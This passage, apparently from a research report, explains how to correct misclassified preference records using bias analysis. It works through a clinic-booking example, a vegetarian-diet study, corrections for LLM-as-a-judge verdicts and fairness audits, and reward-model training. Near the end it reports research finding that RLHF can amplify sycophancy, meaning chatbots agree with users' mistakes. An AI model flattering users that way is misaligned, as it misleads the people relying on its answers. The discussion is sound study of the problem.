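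Predictive values can also be applied to individual records. For each booking, the computer randomly keeps or switches the recorded preference, with probabilities set by the predictive value. It then reruns the original analysis on the altered data, so the researcher can adjust for age, income and other variables in the usual way. A formula for overall shares doesn't allow this adjustment.

### A case study: who is a vegetarian?

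*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 11,180 adults from a US health survey, 2.2% of whom said they were vegetarian. The survey also asked people, up to twice, to list everything they had eaten and drunk the previous day. Of the self-described vegetarians, 68% listed meat, poultry or fish.

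The researchers treated people who listed no meat, poultry or seafood as the true vegetarians. By that standard, self-report had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. They estimated how a vegetarian diet was related to four health problems, correcting for the error in three ways. In the first analysis, they assumed that sensitivity and specificity were the same for people with and without each problem. In the second, they allowed sensitivity and specificity to differ between these groups. In the third, they also allowed differences but used predictive values instead. They repeated the correction 100,000 times in each analysis.

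The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the problem was more common among vegetarians. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Health problem | Self-report, uncorrected | Food lists used directly | Corrected, same error rates | Corrected, separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bone density | 1.11 (0.76–1.63) | 1.27 (0.80–2.01) | 2.16 (1.06–4.94) | 1.33 (0.45–3.54) |
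| High cholesterol | 0.78 (0.53–1.15) | 0.82 (0.58–1.15) | 0.61 (0.33–1.04) | 0.87 (0.35–2.02) |
| Depression | 0.76 (0.45–1.29) | 1.14 (0.69–1.88) | 1.09 (0.41–2.48) | 1.49 (0.34–4.86) |
| Poor bowel health | 1.00 (0.70–1.41) | 0.91 (0.60–1.38) | 1.40 (0.62–3.16) | 1.08 (0.34–3.05) |

A researcher who assumed equal error rates would have reported that vegetarians had about twice the odds of low bone density, with an interval that excludes 1. Allowing the rates to differ lowers the estimated odds ratio to 1.33 and widens the interval to include both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

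The error rates hardly differed between the groups. By the study's counts, specificity was about 98.2% among people with low bone density and 98.7% among the rest. That half-point difference matters because so few people say they are vegetarian. When the recorded share is 2.2%, a false-positive rate of 1% or 2% accounts for much of it. Small differences in error rates would also matter for the hearts that users add to about one chatbot message in a thousand.

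Since every participant had completed at least one food list, Ghoreishi and colleagues could compare the corrected results with results taken directly from the lists. Correcting with separate error rates came close to the food-list results for bone density and cholesterol, but less close for depression, where few vegetarians had the condition. The error rates came from the same lists, so the comparison tests the calculation but not whether the rates would hold elsewhere. Correcting with predictive values instead gave almost the same estimates with narrower intervals, such as 0.64 to 2.65 for bone density.

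The lists are also a doubtful standard for who is vegetarian. About 80 people called themselves vegetarian and listed no meat, while roughly 175 listed no meat but said they were not vegetarian. Many of those 175 had probably gone only a day or two without meat, as the researchers acknowledge. If so, the true sensitivity is well above 32%, and all the corrected figures use the wrong value. The clinic would have a similar problem if its taxi offer didn't cover lost wages, because it would misidentify some patients who prefer to visit.

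### The state of the tools

A spreadsheet is enough for the corrections to the booking log. For more complicated studies, Gerlach-Wood and colleagues found 17 public tools released or updated between 2014 and 2024. Eight are packages for the statistical language R, six are web pages and three are commands for the program Stata. Twelve handle misclassification of a yes-or-no variable, but only one handles misclassification of a variable with more than two categories. Someone correcting a log with clinic, telephone and video appointments would therefore have little choice of software.

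Only five of the tools can run a probabilistic analysis. Seven require specialist knowledge, in some cases because users have to write code to repeat the correction for different values. Users also have to supply the bias parameters themselves. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues give the difficulty of choosing plausible values as another likely reason so few researchers use the method.

### Objections and replies

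An analyst can influence the result through the choice of parameters. A health service that wanted to close clinics could assume a sensitivity of 0.7 for distant patients, and a campaigner for clinics could assume 0.4. But leaving the log uncorrected is also a choice of parameters, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 1, which hardly anybody would defend for the distant patients. Lash and colleagues recommend writing a protocol in advance, publishing the code and explaining why other values were rejected. They also warn against examining only the errors expected to push a result in one direction. A tipping point is harder to manipulate, because the analyst reports the values at which the conclusion changes and readers can judge whether those values are plausible.

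Some assumed error rates produce impossible results, such as a negative share or one above 100%. Edwards and colleagues regard these results as useful because they show that the assumed rates do not fit the data. For the distant patients, a specificity of 0.95 rules out any sensitivity below 0.32. In a probabilistic analysis, researchers commonly discard draws that give impossible results. Goldstein and colleagues object that this treats all the remaining draws as equally likely, although some fit the data much better than others. They suggest giving more weight to draws that fit well. They see a better long-term solution in a fully Bayesian analysis, which does this systematically.

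A study of alcohol and breast cancer in Tehran shows how much discarding can matter. In *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer*, Pakzad, Nedjat and colleagues (2023) suspected that women underreported drinking because of stigma. They had no validation sample, so they combined error rates from nine outside studies. The uncorrected odds ratio was 1.05. Correcting for differential error raised it to between 1.93 and 5.67, depending on the shape of the error-rate distributions and how closely the rates in the two groups were correlated.

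Only 2.9% of the healthy women said they drank. Specificity was about 90% in the outside studies, which would mean that one non-drinker in ten falsely claimed to drink. To fit the data, specificity had to be above 97%. Only about 6% of draws from the triangular distribution that Pakzad and colleagues used for healthy women in that analysis are that high, so the corrected result depends on a small and unrepresentative part of the distribution. Women in Tehran probably had much less reason to invent drinking than to hide it, which the specificity taken from the outside studies did not reflect.

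Bias analysis can also create false confidence. The clinic has a majority in 83% of draws, but that figure is the probability that most distant patients prefer it only if the staff's guess about sensitivity was sound. Goldstein and colleagues describe their probabilistic method as a way of covering plausible scenarios, not as a true correction. Defenders of bias analysis usually reply that it tends to make researchers less confident, as it did with power lines, because it adds a source of uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals leave out.

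Lash and colleagues consider a study's own validation sample potentially the best source of error rates, and worth paying for even if the study has to be smaller. But people who agree to extra questions may differ from those who refuse, so the sample may need a bias analysis of its own. Error rates measured in the same place can also go out of date. Suppose a new bus route raises the distant patients' sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.80 while their preferences stay the same. Their recorded clinic share would rise from 32% to 50%, and a service that still used the old sensitivity would conclude that all of them preferred the clinic.

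## What have similar corrections achieved in machine learning?

The closest tests so far correct the verdicts of AI judges and the data used to measure fairness, but none corrects constrained human choices. They show how the Rogan–Gladen formula behaves on machine-learning data, and how badly it can fail when error rates differ between the things being compared.

### Correcting an AI judge

Developers need thousands of verdicts to measure how often a model answers correctly, or how often people prefer its answers to a competing model's. Human verdicts are expensive, so many developers use another language model instead, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. They usually report the share of answers that the judge accepts.

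Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the share of answers a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of a model's accuracy if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87%.

Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to this problem. They estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers graded by both people and the judge, which epidemiologists would call a validation sample. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six models and treated the human votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, they estimated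 the judge's error rates from a random tenth of the votes and checked the corrected win rates against the rest. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

A developer who pays people to label a calibration set could average their labels and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge as well gives a better estimate, assuming an unlimited supply of its verdicts. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are actually right. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark,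 AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main rival to the Rogan–Gladen correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is off in a random sample that people have also labelled, then subtracts that error from the judge's average on the remaining data:

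estimated share = judge's share in the unlabelled data − (judge's share − human share, both in the labelled sample)

The booking log can take the place of the judge. If 32% of distant patients' bookings are for the clinic, but 60% of a random sample of these patients prefer it, the log understates their preference for it by 28 points. Adding those points to the log's 32% gives an estimate of 60%.

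A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimated share = human share in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's share in the unlabelled data − judge's share in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method. If the judge is useless, λ is 0, which leaves only the average of the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labelled sample only to estimate error rates, not to estimate the true share directly. It then divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which magnifies any noise.

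The difference is large for the distant patients, whose J is 0.45. With 1,000 bookings and 100 validated patients, the Rogan–Gladen estimate had a margin of error of about 19 points. Prediction-powered inference would reduce this to about 10 points, and PPI++ to about 9. But averaging the answers of the 100 validated patients without using the log would also give a margin of about 10, so a log this inaccurate adds little to a good random sample.

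Simulations by Chen and colleagues show the same pattern. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction, most of the possible range from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Each trial had only 40 to 50 human labels, but averaging those labels alone would have given an interval about as wide as the one from PPI++.

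Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled sample to resemble the data it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the true share differs between the two. In the earlier example of a region where 30% of distant patients prefer the clinic and 18.5% of their bookings are for it, adding the 28-point correction would give an estimate of 46.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction ignores the true share in the labelled sample, which makes it less precise, but it stays accurate when that share differs as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same.

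Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a small human-labelled set to limit the judge's error rates to a plausible range. They then look for the failure rate, and the error rates within that range, that best explain all the data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Sorting the answers by the judge's confidence and giving each group its own error rates reduced it by up to about 30%. Limiting the range reduces random error when labels are few, but introduces some bias if the range is wrong.

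### A correction that enlarged the error

The tests described so far mostly estimate one share at a time. Comparing two models is riskier, because the judge may treat their answers differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which correction made a wrong result much worse.

Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Since the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set.

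Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The ranking reversed because the judge was more likely to accept a correct answer from Qwen. On the calibration questions, it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted most of the wrong answers from both models, with a specificity of 0.35 for Gemma and 0.40 for Qwen. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

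Fiedler then simulated a common situation. A developer has labelled answers from an existing model, Qwen, but has no budget to label those of a challenger, Gemma, so the developer corrects both scores with Qwen's error rates. The corrected scores put Gemma 33.0 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

The correction fails because it uses the same specificity and the same J for both models. The amount subtracted for wrongly accepted answers is then the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The corrected difference is just the raw difference divided by J, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can enlarge a difference but can't reverse its sign. In the clinic example, using the average sensitivity for both groups likewise enlarged a false gap from 27 points to 40.

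Fiedler also derives the size of the error. If p is Gemma's true accuracy, the bias in its corrected score is

[p × (Se_Gemma − Se_Qwen) − (1 − p) × (Sp_Gemma − Sp_Qwen)] / J_Qwen

With the biology figures, this is [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] / 0.38, or about −0.46. The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers, and the formula applied that rate to Gemma, so it counted Gemma's rejected correct answers as wrong. The corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24.4%, which is 52 points too low. Most of that gap comes from using Qwen's error rates for Gemma, and the rest is probably chance.

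Using each model's own error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the new estimate was too imprecise to be useful. The estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Gemma's raw score was divided by a J of 0.09, so a one-point change in it changed the corrected score by about 11 points. As a result, the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

PPI++, also calibrated separately for each model, was the only method to put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times the true figure, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly excluded that figure. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true lead. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ relied mainly on the calibration questions, and Gemma's lead was probably larger on those by chance.

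The table gives the estimates for all four subjects that Fiedler tested, with Mistral Large as the judge. Differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| | Math | Biology | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J for Gemma and Qwen | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.09, 0.38 | 0.14, 0.18 | 0.34, 0.45 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 | +2.5 | +9.3 |
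| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 | −33.0 | +12.6 | +20.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −3.7 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −7.3 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 | +14.9 | +1.1 | +4.4 |

In every subject, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. The raw verdicts were almost exactly right for law, but only because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts.

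A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results in biology. It also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, although the two models come from the same family. Something in the way Gemma 3 wrote out its reasoning may have led both judges to reject correct answers.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before correcting anything. In biology this would have given a clear warning, because the difference in J was far from zero. In math it would not have, because the interval for the difference included zero. Yet both the raw verdicts and the shared correction in math put Gemma significantly behind when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats these checks as warnings that can count against a correction but cannot show that one is valid. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better-looking estimate.

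### Asking the same judge ten times

All these corrections need some true labels. One way to try to avoid this is to ask the judge the same question repeatedly and estimate its error rate from how often its answers differ. If it accepts an answer nine times out of ten, this method treats the answer as probably correct and the tenth verdict as probably a mistake. Statisticians call this a latent class model, and the standard version assumes that the mistakes on any one item are independent.

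Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested that assumption with 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether 250 responses agreed with reference answers. Each model judged every response ten times under each of three prompts. The responses came from an easier and a harder part of a benchmark with human labels, which gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and part.

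The judges mostly repeated their mistakes. On the easier part, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. With a correlation of ρ, N verdicts carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ.

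The standard model treated this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations, typically by 31 percentage points. Its nominal 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the value calculated from human labels. Its intervals for the share of correct responses contained the true share in only 24 of the 42 combinations.

Zhang and Martinez proposed a model with one more parameter, for the correlation. On the easier part, its intervals for both quantities contained the reference value in 19 of 21 combinations, though those for the rate of wrong acceptances were about twelve times as wide. Without labels, the model has to assume that the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, so it still fails when J is zero or negative. This happened in seven combinations on the harder part, where the model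 ranked the responses worse than chance.

Revealing the true labels of a tenth of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 12 points to 3 when J was positive, and from 27 to 4 when it was not. The researchers chose labelled items that matched the true mix of correct and incorrect responses, so a random sample would help less. The labels did not help identify which of the other responses were correct.

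The same problem is more extreme with repeated bookings. A latent class model that assumed independent errors would treat ten remote bookings by one distant patient as strong evidence of a preference, even if the lack of a bus explained all ten.

### Bounds when nobody has true labels

Using several different judges instead of repeating one does not guarantee independent mistakes, because judges that learned from similar data can share them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, without assuming independence, the share of cases where the true answer is yes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many models and prompts agree. This is because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that the judges answer yes at least as often when the truth is yes does not help, because they could still answer yes equally often when the truth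 is no.

Outside evidence about the judges narrows the range. Suppose a judge says yes to a share w of the items, and earlier checks show that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. The true share then lies between

(w + b − 1) / b and w / a

The upper limit holds because the judge marks yes on at least a fraction a of the true cases, so there cannot be more than w / a of them. The lower limit counts as true only the yes verdicts beyond the largest number that could be false alarms.

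Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied this to 1,000 texts that experts had classified as toxic or not. GPT-4 classified 56.2% of them as toxic. Its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%, allowing for sampling error, so the true share was between 46.8% and 74.4%, a range that includes the experts' figure of 65.0%. Adding classifications from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three and determined both limits. Recording only how many models classified each text as toxic, and not which ones, made the range much wider.

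These limits suit judges known to be fairly accurate, but for a constrained choice the useful evidence is often that the record is inaccurate. Suppose the health service knows only that the distant patients' sensitivity is at least 0.4 and their specificity at least 0.9. If 32% of these patients book the clinic, between 24% and 80% could prefer it. The lower limit of 24% applies only if everyone who prefers the clinic manages to book it. If data on car ownership and bus routes showed that sensitivity was at most 0.6, the lower limit would rise to 44%.

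### Fairness measures

Fairness audits test whether a model works equally well for different groups. Like reward models, they depend on records that may be wrong. Auditors use several measures. Demographic parity requires the model to give favourable predictions to the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to have the same sensitivity and specificity in each group. Predictive parity requires its favourable predictions to be correct equally often in each group.

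*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined how three kinds of data error affect these measures on 14 standard data sets. The recorded outcome may be a stand-in for the intended one, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure the quality of its employees. The data may leave people out, as when a bank knows repayment histories only for customers whose loans it approved. Or the organization's own policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some customers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. Every data set had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

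The method is a form of bias analysis. The researchers draw a diagram of how the error arises, set a limit on its size, and have a computer search for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. They trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, a set of US census records often used for predicting income. When they allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and up to 5% missing people, the upper limit on unfairness rose to the highest value the measure can take. Small errors can have this effect because the measure depends on small subgroups. If only 4% of the people in a data set are women with high incomes, errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

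Demographic parity was the most robust measure across the data sets, since it does not use the recorded outcome, and predictive parity was the least robust. These results describe worst cases, and the actual error may distort the measures far less. An earlier analysis of COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, had assumed that records miss some offences but never include false ones, the same one-way error as in the booking log. When Fawkes and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming error in the opposite direction, the limits changed.

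Later work has mostly studied when such errors do harm, or calculated limits, rather than correcting the measures. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels lead to more discrimination when other features reveal which group a person belongs to. In the booking log, a patient's address could reveal this. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) calculate ranges for measures of how a prediction would have changed if the person had belonged to another group.

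Sometimes the auditor also has to guess who belongs to which group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) summarizes results showing that auditors using guessed groups can usually calculate bounds on unfairness but not its exact size. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) treats guessed race as a misclassified variable and explains how it can distort an audit even when most guesses are right, but does not propose a correction.

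### From AI judges to human choices

The algebra applies to any yes-or-no record, so the failures in these tests could also occur with human choices. Near and distant patients correspond to Qwen and Gemma. The record is more sensitive for near patients, and applying their error rates to distant patients would make the comparison worse. If few of the distant patients who prefer the clinic can book it, J will be low for that group. Separate error rates will then give a valid but very wide interval, and a random sample of patients given free transport will be more informative than the log.

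The tests had advantages that a study of human choices would lack. A developer can rerun a judge on the same answers, change its instructions, or replace it without changing which answers are correct, but offering a patient free transport for a year may change what the patient wants. Developers can also label more answers whenever an estimate is too imprecise, whereas each better measurement of a constrained preference requires someone to lift the constraint.

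The most important difference is in what counts as the truth. Fiedler used the answer key to an exam. In the Chatbot Arena tests, Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues treated people's votes as correct, so their corrections made the AI judge agree better with the voters. If voters preferred flattering answers because of social pressure, a perfect correction would reproduce that preference. Human preferences also have no single answer key. A calibration set can measure how far the log departs from what distant patients would choose today if travel were free, but only after the health service has decided that this is its target.

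## How could a reward model be corrected for constrained choices?

No published study appears to have run a full quantitative bias analysis on people's preference data and then trained an AI system on the result. Researchers have tested most parts of such a correction separately, usually on simulated data or on other problems. Metz and colleagues describe the basic idea, which is to estimate the bias in people's feedback by comparing it with a reference set of labels, and then apply that estimate to new feedback.

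### The nearest working method

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a correction in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They train reward models on signals such as clicks and copies. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it too. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. If p is the probability of liking the answer and t the probability of acting, the chance of a copy is p × t. In epidemiological terms, a copy is a test of whether the user liked the answer, with a sensitivity of t and a specificity of 1.

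If a user doesn't copy an answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt). ImplicitRM counts the answer as liked with that weight and as disliked with the remaining weight, updates its estimates of p and t, and repeats. The team tested the method on three public data sets with explicit ratings, hiding some of the positive ratings at simulated rates. They report that ImplicitRM learned accurate reward models and improved the language models trained with them.

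A developer cannot separate p from t using a log alone, just as the booking rate could not separate how many patients prefer the clinic from how many can travel. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased holds only if the method has correctly estimated how likely users are to have liked the answers they did not copy. Swapping the estimates of p and t would also fit the copies equally well, because the formula multiplies them. The developer therefore needs outside evidence about t, such as a validation sample. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, describes a related method that combines a model of labelling errors with weights for how likely users are to respond at all.

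### The proposed procedure

For the booking assistant, a full correction would go as follows:

1. State the target preference and the constraint. The target here is what patients would book if travel were easy, and the constraint is the journey. This target suits a decision about funding a bus, but not advice to a patient who must book this week.
2. Estimate the sensitivity and specificity of bookings in each group, and for each kind of option if they might differ. A trial that offers free taxis to a random sample of patients could supply these figures.
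3. Draw one plausible set of rates from distributions that describe the uncertainty about them.
4. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each patient prefers the clinic, and relabel or reweight the booking accordingly.
5. Refit the reward model.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new draws.
7. Train an assistant on each reward model and compare what the assistants do.

Steps 3 to 6 come from record-level bias analysis, which Ghoreishi and colleagues used in their study of vegetarians. They could refit a logistic regression 100,000 times, but refitting a large language model that often would take too much computation. A single round of reinforcement learning took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 specialized processors. A developer could instead use a few dozen draws spread over the plausible range, and refit only a small network that scores the language model's internal representation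 of each text. Comparing the assistants could also take less computation with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Giving every reward model the same answers would show where their choices differ, without training the language model again.

Comparing the assistants matters because different reward models can lead to the same decisions. Suppose again that staff think the distant patients' sensitivity is most likely 0.50 and certainly between 0.35 and 0.70. An assistant that lists the same option first for everyone would list the clinic first throughout this range, because even at 0.70 about 51% of all patients prefer it. An assistant that takes distance into account would list remote consultations first for distant patients in 17% of draws. The health service would therefore need better data only for the second assistant.

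### Relabelling the bookings

The table applies step 4 to 100 near patients and 100 distant ones. As before, sensitivity is 0.95 for near patients and 0.50 for distant ones, and specificity is 0.95 for both.

| Booking | Patients | Chance of preferring the clinic | Expected number who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, clinic | 59 | 97% | 57 |
| Near, remote | 41 | 7% | 3 |
| Distant, clinic | 32 | 94% | 30 |
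| Distant, remote | 68 | 44% | 30 |
| All | 200 | 60% | 120 |

The weights restore the true share of 60%, and the fitted reward gap changes from −0.18 to +0.41. Most of the correction comes from the distant patients who booked remote consultations.

To relabel these bookings, a computer would switch each one to the clinic with a probability of 44%, changing about 30 of the 68. To reweight them, it would enter each booking twice, once as a preference for the clinic with a weight of 0.44 and once as a preference for remote with a weight of 0.56. Reweighting adds no randomness, but relabelling lets developers keep their existing training code.

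The chance that someone who booked remote prefers the clinic is

p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

For distant patients this is 0.30 / 0.68, or 44%. But the formula requires p, the true share who prefer the clinic, which the developer is trying to estimate. Using the recorded 32% for p would give a chance of 20% and a relabelled share of only 40%.

The developer can first calculate p with the Rogan–Gladen formula, or can use the 40% as a new value of p and recalculate the weights for the original bookings. The recalculation gives 45%, repeating it gives 49%, and after twelve rounds the share is within one point of 60%. Statisticians call this repeated method the expectation–maximization algorithm. It reaches the right answer because the developer already knows the sensitivity and specificity, whereas ImplicitRM must also estimate t.

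A developer can also leave the labels alone and put the error rates into the training penalty. If d is the reward for the clinic minus the reward for remote, the penalties are

- for a clinic booking: −ln[Se σ(d) + (1 − Sp)(1 − σ(d))]
- for a remote booking: −ln[(1 − Se) σ(d) + Sp(1 − σ(d))]

This extends Xu and colleagues' penalty, which has one flip probability for both directions. With the distant patients' rates and a recorded share of 32%, the average penalty is lowest when σ(d) is 0.6, as it should be.

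Using the same weights for a whole group can hide differences within it. Suppose a group of distant patients has equal numbers of older and younger people, and 80% of the older patients and 40% of the younger ones prefer the clinic. The recorded shares choosing the clinic are 41% and 23%. Applying the group's weights, 94% for clinic bookings and 44% for remote ones, gives estimates of 64% and 56%. The average is correct, but the difference shrinks from 40 points to 9. The weights need to reflect each patient's age. Among those who booked remote, the chance of preferring the clinic is 68% for older patients and 26% for younger ones. Ghoreishi and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own analysis, because they reassigned people's diets in each simulation while leaving related variables unchanged.

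### When to model the choice set instead

If the health service knows which patients can travel, it can model their options directly and learn only from those who could have taken either appointment. This method requires no error rates, and the service can estimate how preferences vary with age or illness in the usual way. The method is better when a constraint removes an option entirely, the service has recorded which patients are affected, and patients who have that option share the preferences of similar patients who don't.

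The last condition may fail. Suppose 60 of 100 distant patients prefer the clinic, and 30 of them have a car. The other 40 prefer remote care, and 10 of them have a car. Three-quarters of the car owners prefer the clinic, so a choice-set model fitted to them would estimate that 75% of all the distant patients do. If all 30 car owners who prefer the clinic book it and nobody books it by mistake, a random validation sample would show a sensitivity of 0.5. The records would show 30% of patients booking the clinic, and dividing that by 0.5 gives the correct 60%. Sensitivity is measured among the patients who prefer the clinic, so it already reflects any link between access and preference.

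Error rates also work for constraints that discourage a choice without making it impossible. A rater who fears losing work could still pick the frank answer, so it belongs in the choice set, but many raters who prefer it may be recorded as preferring another answer.

When the service knows only the average rate of access, and access is unrelated to preference, the two approaches are equivalent. If 40% of patients can travel, 0.4 is the probability of access in the choice-set model and the sensitivity in bias analysis.

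Researchers who study search engines and recommender systems use a third method. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) weights each click by one divided by the chance that the user saw the result. Similarly, if half of the distant patients who prefer the clinic manage to book it, each of their clinic bookings would count twice. The method fails if users had no chance of seeing a relevant result, just as no weight can recover the preferences of a group in which nobody could reach the clinic. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) adds that such estimates often have high variance. If only one in 20 of the patients who prefer the clinic could book it, each booking would count 20 times, so one extra booking would change the estimate by 20 patients.

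### Countless features and unrecorded constraints

A booking has two options, but two chatbot answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy, agreement with the user and much else. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and validating 50 comparisons for each would take more than 51,000 careful judgements. Developers would therefore have to estimate error rates for only a few features that the suspected constraint is likely to affect. For social pressure, the obvious feature is whether an answer agrees with the user. Developers could then use a regression to pool information across similar kinds of comparison.

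The reward model may still learn from a feature nobody checked. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that several superficial features of text had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. Correcting for agreement would not remove a bias towards length, for example. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing the answers that the corrected reward model scores highest with the answers people choose when the constraint is absent.

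Sometimes the constraint is missing from the data. If the health service did not know where patients live, it could still use the average sensitivity of 0.725 to recover the overall share of 60%. But it could not tell which remote bookings to relabel, and the reward model might still learn that patients who mention bus timetables dislike the clinic. Local transport data could supply rough probabilities of access. For raters, their employer would have to supply records of their working conditions. Without such records, a developer would have to use a tipping point analysis instead.

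### Small errors that training enlarges

Suppose the developer assumes that the distant patients' sensitivity is 0.60 when it is 0.50. The corrected share is then 49% instead of 60%, and the reward gap is −0.04 instead of +0.41. If the assistant starts by recommending each appointment equally often, and the penalty for changing its behaviour has a strength of 0.1, training on the correct gap would lead it to recommend the clinic 98% of the time, compared with 41% for the wrong gap. Even the correct reward leads the assistant to recommend the clinic almost every time, although 40% of patients prefer remote consultations, because the reward model represents only an average.

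Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that under weak optimization, training makes a chatbot agree with users' mistakes more often when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. They tested this by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where every question contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of candidate answers grew, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

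Correcting the average reward may not be enough when optimization is strong. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger optimization. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5. The agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.05, so weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. But when β is 1, the few overrated answers more than double the odds of agreement.

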